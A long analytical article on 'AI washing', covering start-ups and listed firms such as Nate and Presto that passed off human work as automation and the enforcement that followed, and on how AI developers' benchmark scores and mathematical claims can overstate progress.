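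In autumn 2021 Nate's engineers added bots, simpler programs that worked only on websites they had been trained on. Saniger had told investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a new product. The Information reported that between 60 and 100 per cent of orders were handled manually during 2021. That range fits the authorities' account if the lower figure comes from the end of the year, after the engineers added the bots.

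Customers got their trainers whether software or people placed the orders, but the difference mattered a great deal to investors. Suppose, for illustration, that a contractor earns $6 an hour and spends five minutes on each order. Ten million orders would cost $5 million in wages, and twice as many would cost twice as much. Working software could handle the extra orders for little more than the cost of running the computers. Nate told investors that doing without people would let it grow in this way.

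### How the work stayed hidden

Before one of the funds invested, one of its employees successfully bought something through Nate's app. This showed that Nate could place an order, but not whether software or a person in a call centre had placed it. Since goods take days to arrive, few shoppers would notice whether the checkout had taken ten seconds or ten minutes.

The SEC alleges that Saniger also had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete test purchases, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would promptly process any later orders. According to The Information, when one investor ordered Levi's jeans, Saniger told colleagues in a chat channel that the order needed processing right away.

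Prosecutors say Saniger also kept most of Nate's staff from seeing the automation rate, by restricting access to the dashboard that showed it and telling employees that the figure was a trade secret. Honest companies keep performance data secret too, so the excuse would not have sounded strange.

An investor could have run a harder test by placing several hundred orders at once, from accounts Nate did not recognise, and timing them. Good software would have handled most of them as fast as a single order, while orders sent to a call centre would have queued. Reading the order logs would have been simpler, if Nate had allowed it.

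The Information published its doubts in June 2022. Nate failed to raise another round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The First Real Test* (2026) that pretrial motions were due in September and that the court had set a conference for 5 November. The SEC's separate lawsuit was moving more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain.

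### Presto's non-intervention rate

The listed company Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking drive-through orders. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings in the agency's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on speech technology from another company, Hi Auto, but Presto described it to investors as "our technology". Presto then introduced its own version, which transcribed customers' speech and showed the text to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order by hand. Meanwhile, Presto stated in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking.

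Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. An order typed in the Philippines counted as a success, though investors would naturally have taken the rate to mean that no person was involved. If the rate had covered all human involvement, it would have been zero for the original version and about 30 per cent for a newer one that Presto began testing in June 2023.

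Presto's figure might be useful to a restaurant manager because it indicates how often staff have to stop and take an order. It was a bad figure to give investors, since Presto itself hired the remote workers. Several executives saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". The executive was right about the order entry but slightly understated the role of speech recognition.

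Presto corrected its filings only after learning that the SEC was investigating, and its first correction was still misleading. In November 2023 it said that over 70 per cent of orders needed a human agent. A month later it explained that this applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that at most of the others every order needed one. Even by Presto's own definition, the average non-intervention rate was 85 per cent.

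Presto had received about $50 million from investors when it went public in September 2022, and it raised another $9.5 million the following May. The SEC imposed no fine, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' legal liability. The SEC said it had considered the company's finances and cooperation. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in the shares.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold software development assisted by an AI called Natasha. It raised more than $450 million and collapsed in May 2025. News sites soon reported that it had used 700 engineers in India to fake its AI.

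The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the story, but withdrew it in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* after interviewing former employees. The former employees said that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used the commercial language models GPT and Claude. Builder.ai also used between 500 and 1,000 outside developers in several countries to build customers' apps. It hadn't hidden them. Its 2021 marketing, written in Natasha's voice, promised to build apps with "my network of geeks". The Financial Times traced the claim about the 700 engineers to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting.

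The story is implausible even without the evidence of former employees, who have their own reputations to protect. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that a person pretending to be a coding assistant might take 10 to 30 minutes to answer, which users would notice. By 2024 it would also have made no sense to pay 700 people to imitate something that a language model did faster.

The rumour may have seemed credible because of an older and better-sourced report. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal found that human engineers were doing most of Builder.ai's coding while the company promoted its AI, according to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*. That supports the accusation that the company exaggerated in 2019, but not the claim that Natasha was a fake in 2025. Corrections have also been slow to spread, and a September 2025 entry in an international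 database of AI incidents was still titled *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (OECD, 2025).

The evidence about Builder.ai's sales is stronger. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025) reported in March that the company itself had confirmed cutting its revenue estimate for the second half of 2024 by about 25 per cent. The larger revisions come from unnamed people who spoke to the press. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse* relays the Financial Times's figures, in which 2024 sales fell from $220 million to about $55 million and 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million. The 2023 revision is more damaging because the $180 million was supposed to be money from sales already made. The $220 million began as a forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai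 Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025), and an honest forecast can be badly wrong.

Some reports also accused Builder.ai of inflating its revenue by exchanging invoices of similar size with the Indian company VerSe. VerSe's co-founder called this "baseless and false" in Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*. Combs (2025) reported that prosecutors in Manhattan subpoenaed current and former staff days before the company declared insolvency. Indian authorities filed a criminal complaint against the founder in April 2026, but it concerns money from a defunct electronics manufacturer, according to Crosby's (2026) *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds*.

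### Securities fraud and deceptive advertising

The United States has not needed a special AI law for these cases. Its main securities fraud rule prohibits false or misleading statements about something important to investors in connection with buying or selling shares. The SEC has to show that the person knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The rule covers private companies such as Nate as well as listed ones. The SEC used a different provision against Presto, one that requires it to show only negligence.

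A statement such as "our success rate is 97 per cent" is easier to prosecute than a promise such as "we will automate shopping". The main cases against companies and their executives so far are:

| Date brought | Defendant | Subject of the allegations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | Using AI to predict successful companies | $225,000 penalty |
| March 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | "Expert AI-driven forecasts" | $175,000 penalty |
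| September 2024 | Former head of Kubient, an advertising company | Invented results for fraud-detection software | A year and a day in prison, after a guilty plea in a parallel criminal case |
| January 2025 | Presto | Drive-through orders without human order takers | Order to stop, no fine |
| April 2025 | Saniger of Nate | Automated shopping | Not guilty plea |
| April 2026 | Former heads of iLearningEngines, an AI company | Invented customers and revenue | Indicted |

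The two advisers, like Presto, settled without admitting or denying the findings. Quinn Emanuel therefore regards the Nate case as the first real test of how far liability for AI washing extends. The Nate charges came after a change of government, and *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, treats this as a sign of both agencies' lasting interest in the issue.

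Some of these cases are not about how well an AI worked. Prosecutors say that 90 per cent of iLearningEngines' $421 million in revenue for 2023 was false, according to a summary by Gupta (2026) for the news app Inshorts. That would be accounting fraud whatever the company sold. According to IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026), the SEC alleged in October 2026 that two scams took at least $15.3 million from small investors with the help of supposed AI trading bots. In those two cases, "AI" seems to have been little more than a way to attract investors.

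The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) separately protects customers, and can act against advertising likely to mislead a reasonable buyer even if the seller did not mean to deceive. One of five AI cases it announced in September 2024 was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53 per cent, close to guessing. Both companies had real software, but they lacked evidence that it was as good as they claimed.

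### How common is it?

Court cases prove that AI washing happens, but they are a poor guide to how often. Investigators mostly hear about companies that have collapsed, lost investors' money or attracted a journalist's attention. A start-up that secretly used people for two years and then got its software working would probably have satisfied its investors and avoided a lawsuit. Nate might have done this if its money had lasted. When the charges came out, Gizmodo noted that Amazon, OpenAI and Google had introduced agents meant to shop online, although users found them slow and unreliable. A working product would not have made Saniger's alleged 2020 statements true, but probably nobody would have gone back to check them.

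The best-known attempt at a count is from 2019, when the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies. It found evidence that AI was important to the product at about 60 per cent of them. Outside websites and analysts had often applied the label, so the other 40 per cent had not necessarily lied. The review also predates ChatGPT. A start-up can now connect its product to a commercial language model in an afternoon, so almost any company can truthfully say that it uses AI. It is more useful to know how much of the work the AI does, but that is much harder for an outsider to find out.

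A good estimate of how many startups sold human work as AI would need a random sample of companies, their claims to investors, and records of who or what completed each task. Cohney and colleagues could audit fifty token sales because anyone can read a smart contract on a public blockchain, but order logs are private. Until the SEC began asking, Presto had not disclosed how many of its orders were entered by people.

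## Test scores in AI model announcements

Presto reported a non-intervention rate above 95 per cent by counting only interventions by restaurant staff. Developers of large language models also choose what to count, although their software does the work itself. They usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI models. Outsiders can run many of these tests themselves, so they can often measure how much a developer's choice changed the score.

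### How a score is produced

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes its procedure for FrontierMath, a set of 338 maths problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, each model gets the problem with advice to plan first and check its answer. It can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It can use up to a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, but must submit an answer after 660,000. It earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one.

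Changing any of these arrangements can change the same model's score. OpenAI reported higher FrontierMath results for its o3 model than Epoch AI found. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's test, so its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* only suggests possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), allowed more computing, or used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290.

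Scores also depend on the number of attempts. GPT-5 Pro scored 13 per cent in each of two runs on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 17 per cent if problems solved in either run are counted. In December 2024 the non-profit ARC Prize tested o3 on its visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 75.7 per cent with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples, which used 172 times as much computing.

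Developers also choose which tests and rivals to show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, opens with scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 per cent on a game-playing test called ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a security test. It later reports 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and compares that score with the one for OpenAI's own previous model. This is ordinary advertising, but someone who read only the opening might think the model gets near-perfect scores on every test.

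A model can also score well because it saw the questions, or even the answers, during training. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, so it could check whether the model did better on the problems OpenAI had. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. A leak would produce the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had access to all the problems but only some of the solutions, and the model solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check found no leak but could have missed a small one.

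### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into scores with a formula much like the one for ranking chess players:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model 100 points ahead wins 64 per cent of the time. The formula lets LMArena rank models that it has never compared directly.

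Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the version they could download. The public version gave shorter answers, without the experimental version's emojis. Skila AI, a minor news site, reports that the public version later ranked 32nd.

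LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the company had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The second-place result was genuine, but a model unavailable to the public had earned it, so Meta overclaimed by using it to promote the model it released.

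Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking itself favoured a few large companies. They combined records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In their own sample of contests, they found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants in March 2025 alone, shortly before the launch. Another 16 were in the separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants in the main ranking, the start-up Reka had one and university laboratories had none. A company could publish the score of the variant it liked best and keep the others secret.

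The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30 per cent. When they trained models on different mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they said so in the paper.

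### Publishing the best of 27

Suppose that a company enters 27 equally good variants. Each has a true score of 1,300, but because only so many people have voted, each measured score has a random error of about 10 points. The best of 27 such scores will on average be about two errors above the true value:

average gain ≈ 2.0 × 10 = 20 points

The company can therefore publish a score of 1,320 without having improved anything. Testing two variants would add about 6 points, ten about 15 and fifty about 22, so the first ten give most of the gain. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53 per cent of votes against the lower-rated model. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

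Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference was within the margins of error. This is correct, since the margins were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a random error of about 10, as in the example. But it does not answer the complaint, because a company that is allowed to hide its lower score benefits from this kind of noise.

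The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 variants in a simulation added about 100 points, and in another they say that testing 20 added about 50. The same simulation could not produce both figures, because testing more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

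A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a random error of about 5 points, while a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a spread of about 65. Voting noise is much smaller than that once a few thousand people have voted, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. The company would then be picking a model that voters did prefer, which LMArena considers a good use of the ranking. That defence works only if the company releases the model it picked, which Meta did not do.

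LMArena also pointed out that the gain fades as new people vote. If a company chose its variant after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would roughly halve a 20-point bonus, and a total of 18,000 new votes would cut it to about 2. But news coverage comes at the start, when the bonus is largest. For companies that had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena therefore planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as LMArena's system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every score and limiting companies to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would be the better remedy because readers could then work out the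 bonus themselves.

A fall from second place to 32nd is much too large for luck to explain, and the customisation is the more likely cause. Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' final scores, so outsiders do not know how much Meta gained from testing 27 of them.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A model plays simple grid games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took, so a score of 70 per cent does not mean it won 70 per cent of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the records that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the well-known models with 0.37 per cent, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI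 Models*.

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The result puzzled the model's developers because it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much as before.

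The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison flatters OpenAI because the 38.3 per cent came from the public games. Even under the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher on those games than in ARC Prize's main table, which is the source of the Opus 5 score. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, nevertheless accepted OpenAI's main point. He considers it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software designed for the benchmark.

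ARC Prize now publishes results from both standard and adapted setups. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, at about $19,000. Both scores are the best from six levels of reasoning effort. The level made little difference on the adapted setup, where the lowest score was 96.7 per cent, but scores on the standard one went as low as 17.5 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

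Both November scores are true. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal memory, which helps researchers compare models from different companies. The adapted setup shows what the model can do with the memory system its developer built for it, which matters more to customers who will use that system. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. News outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapted setup with its predecessor's 7.8 per cent on the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later drew attention to the gap between the setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in less than two months.

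That is still extremely fast, and other companies made progress too. By mid-November ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote that Astra seemed to be a real advance and that the open question was how robust its abilities were. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that scored 75.56 per cent using an open model, a single graphics processor and no internet connection. The system was built for the benchmark, so it would fail Chollet's test of fairness, but it shows that a good score now requires little hardware.

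### Getting it right every time

A high score can hide occasional failures at things a model usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times without tools. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries.

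The researchers, who work at Google, then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be correct.

If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 out of 16 right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figures are higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while few failed on the other three. Asking again will therefore often produce the same wrong answer. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

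Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. Strictly, a single-try score is an average. The ceiling is the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, which was 100 per cent for all five leading models. But their argument holds for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, because a 16-step process can fail if any one step goes wrong.

Models look less reliable on these questions than they would be on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of seven earlier models had got wrong. Human testers were not checked for whether they would be right 16 times out of 16, but they averaged 90.8 per cent on the questions they saw. That was below the best models' results on a single try, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer.

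### Wrong about size or about direction?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good test of whether inflated scores gave a false picture of progress, because it seemed so far out of reach. One mathematics professor could barely solve some of the problems and hoped that AI would score zero, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks explained*. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model managed about 5 per cent, as QbitAI (2026) recalled in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Digital Applied (2026) gives a score of roughly 88 per cent for Claude Fable 5 the following June. With the results from Epoch and OpenAI, the record looks like this:

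| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88%, corrected problems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98%, corrected problems |

Part of the jump in June came from corrections to the test. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, and scores rose across the board on the corrected version, which suggests that some right answers had been marked wrong. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. Even if it had also been right on all 12 corrected problems and had solved none of those removed, its score would have been 30 out of 41, or 73 per cent. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem. The errors can therefore explain some of the rise, but not how models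 went from solving most of the problems to solving nearly all of them within months.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, also rose. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, which the test's designers considered too low to be meaningful. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

Inflated scores have misled people about the size of particular advances, but hardly at all about the direction of progress across the field. Some published scores were too low, including GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent and probably most of the early FrontierMath results. Scores are less reliable for comparing companies. Someone who believed the Arena ranking in April 2025 would have thought that Meta had almost caught up with Google, but the model Meta had released was well behind.

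Scores can also make a model seem more broadly capable than it is. The models that Singh and colleagues trained on Arena data improved greatly on one kind of test and barely on anything else, and a developer who aims at a benchmark may get the same result without cheating. ARC Prize guards against this by keeping many of its games private. But it also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence.

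Epoch has since moved to problems whose answers nobody could have leaked. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, lower than the best score on Tier 4 when that tier was new, but it settled two conjectures that no mathematician had.

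## AI companies' mathematical results, October 2025 to December 2026

Epoch's newest test uses Erdős problems, which were also the subject of the best-known overclaim about AI and mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the ten problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

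The claim had grown as it was repeated. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that the mathematician Mark Sellke first wrote, correctly, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which was false. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, deleted his own version and said that people had misunderstood him, an explanation that Marcus did not believe. To "find" a solution can mean to locate it in a library, but "previously unsolved" cannot be read that way.

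Four questions about a result like this are easy to confuse: whether the mathematics is correct, whether it is new, who deserves the credit, and what it shows about the model's general abilities. The ten solutions were correct, but none was new, and the credit belonged to the people who had published them. They showed that GPT-5 was good at searching. Bloom thought this was already useful and impressive, and that OpenAI had no need to describe it as something else.

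### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

Seven months later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem, one of the most famous. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found that a more cleverly scaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he thought that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed positive ε, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

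Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The proof was also new, and the model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. According to Quanta Magazine, related techniques solved other important problems within days. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later listed five papers that followed from the result. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, co-wrote one, which disproved a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers.

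OpenAI called this the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem" central to a field, in a statement quoted by Futurism. The wording is as bold as Weil's, but this time outsiders had confirmed the mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. One success does not show how often a model can make such contributions.

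In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a formula stretches or squashes space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another formula of the same kind can always undo the original. A counterexample needs such a determinant and two different inputs that give the same output, because the input then can't be recovered from the output.

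Anyone with algebra software can check both properties. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have come from brute force. Alpöge's example uses three variables, but it also disproves the conjecture for any larger number, because the map can leave the extra variables unchanged. It does not affect the two-variable case.

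### What a proof checker can settle

Most of the later results came with a computer-checked proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes out the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the rules or from something already proved, including steps that a human referee might skim in a long manuscript.

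This thoroughness makes the files very long. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version that followed had 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. The original proof could cite a deep earlier theorem, but nobody had yet put that theorem into Lean, so the Lean version had to prove it from first principles.

Once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, the remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement doesn't mean what mathematicians set out to prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to check this. For example, one prize problem requires the force on a fluid to vary smoothly. Without that condition the problem would be much easier, and the kernel would still accept a correct proof of it. But carefully reading a one-page statement is far less work than refereeing hundreds of pages.

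Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether it is new or who deserves credit. The ten published solutions from October 2025 would all have passed if someone had written them in Lean. A Lean file also doesn't record how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much help it had.

### Astra's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. Quartz (2026) reported that the company published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs containing no "sorry", Lean's marker for an unproved step. One result lowered the known limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Another concerned groups, which are collections of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and reversed. It showed that some groups cannot be approximated by finite ones in the way mathematicians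 call sofic. The list also included three more Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models were dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

OpenAI first wrote that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists soon objected. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the ball-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own in the manuscript. The key step in the proof about groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, both co-written by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said these papers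 showed that people had not been stuck.

OpenAI changed the wording. An ordinary reader would have taken the original sentence to mean that the experts had run out of ideas, which was wrong for at least two of the ten problems. The sentence could still be literally true, since the main results may not have advanced even as the tools for reaching them improved.

Miller went further and accused OpenAI of deliberately and systematically ignoring earlier work, which he said pointed to research misconduct. The evidence for intent is weaker. Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and blamed "the big PR machine". A model trained on many papers can also reproduce an argument without indicating its source. That would explain a missing citation but not excuse it, because the people preparing OpenAI's manuscript could have asked specialists in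 each field before the company announced the results.

Thom called the proof about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Howlett was less impressed, concluding that the model had superhuman patience for assembling other people's ideas but had not made a profound leap. This seems right about the two proofs he described, but it is much less useful as a guide to what AI could do next, because many important human proofs also combine known ideas that nobody had thought to put together.

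OpenAI estimated that the tokens for the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total, at an earlier model's rates. Willison (2026) read this as $2,000 per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems Astra had failed to solve. If the model had also failed on 90 others at the same price, each success would have cost ten times as much. The number of failures matters for estimating how good the model is at research, but does not affect whether the ten proofs are right.

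### Navier–Stokes

The next result was far more expensive and caused a much worse dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecasters to predict the weather, but mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow part of a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

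The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem gives four statements, and a proof of any one solves it. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D are that a fluid with a smooth outside force can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In its solution, a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms that describe the vortex's motion grow without limit but almost cancel, leaving a smooth force.

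This meets the official conditions for solving the prize problem. The proof doesn't decide A or B, so it leaves open whether a fluid can do this without being pushed. Scientific American notes that most experts state the problem without a force, because they had assumed a force would make no difference. The result has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

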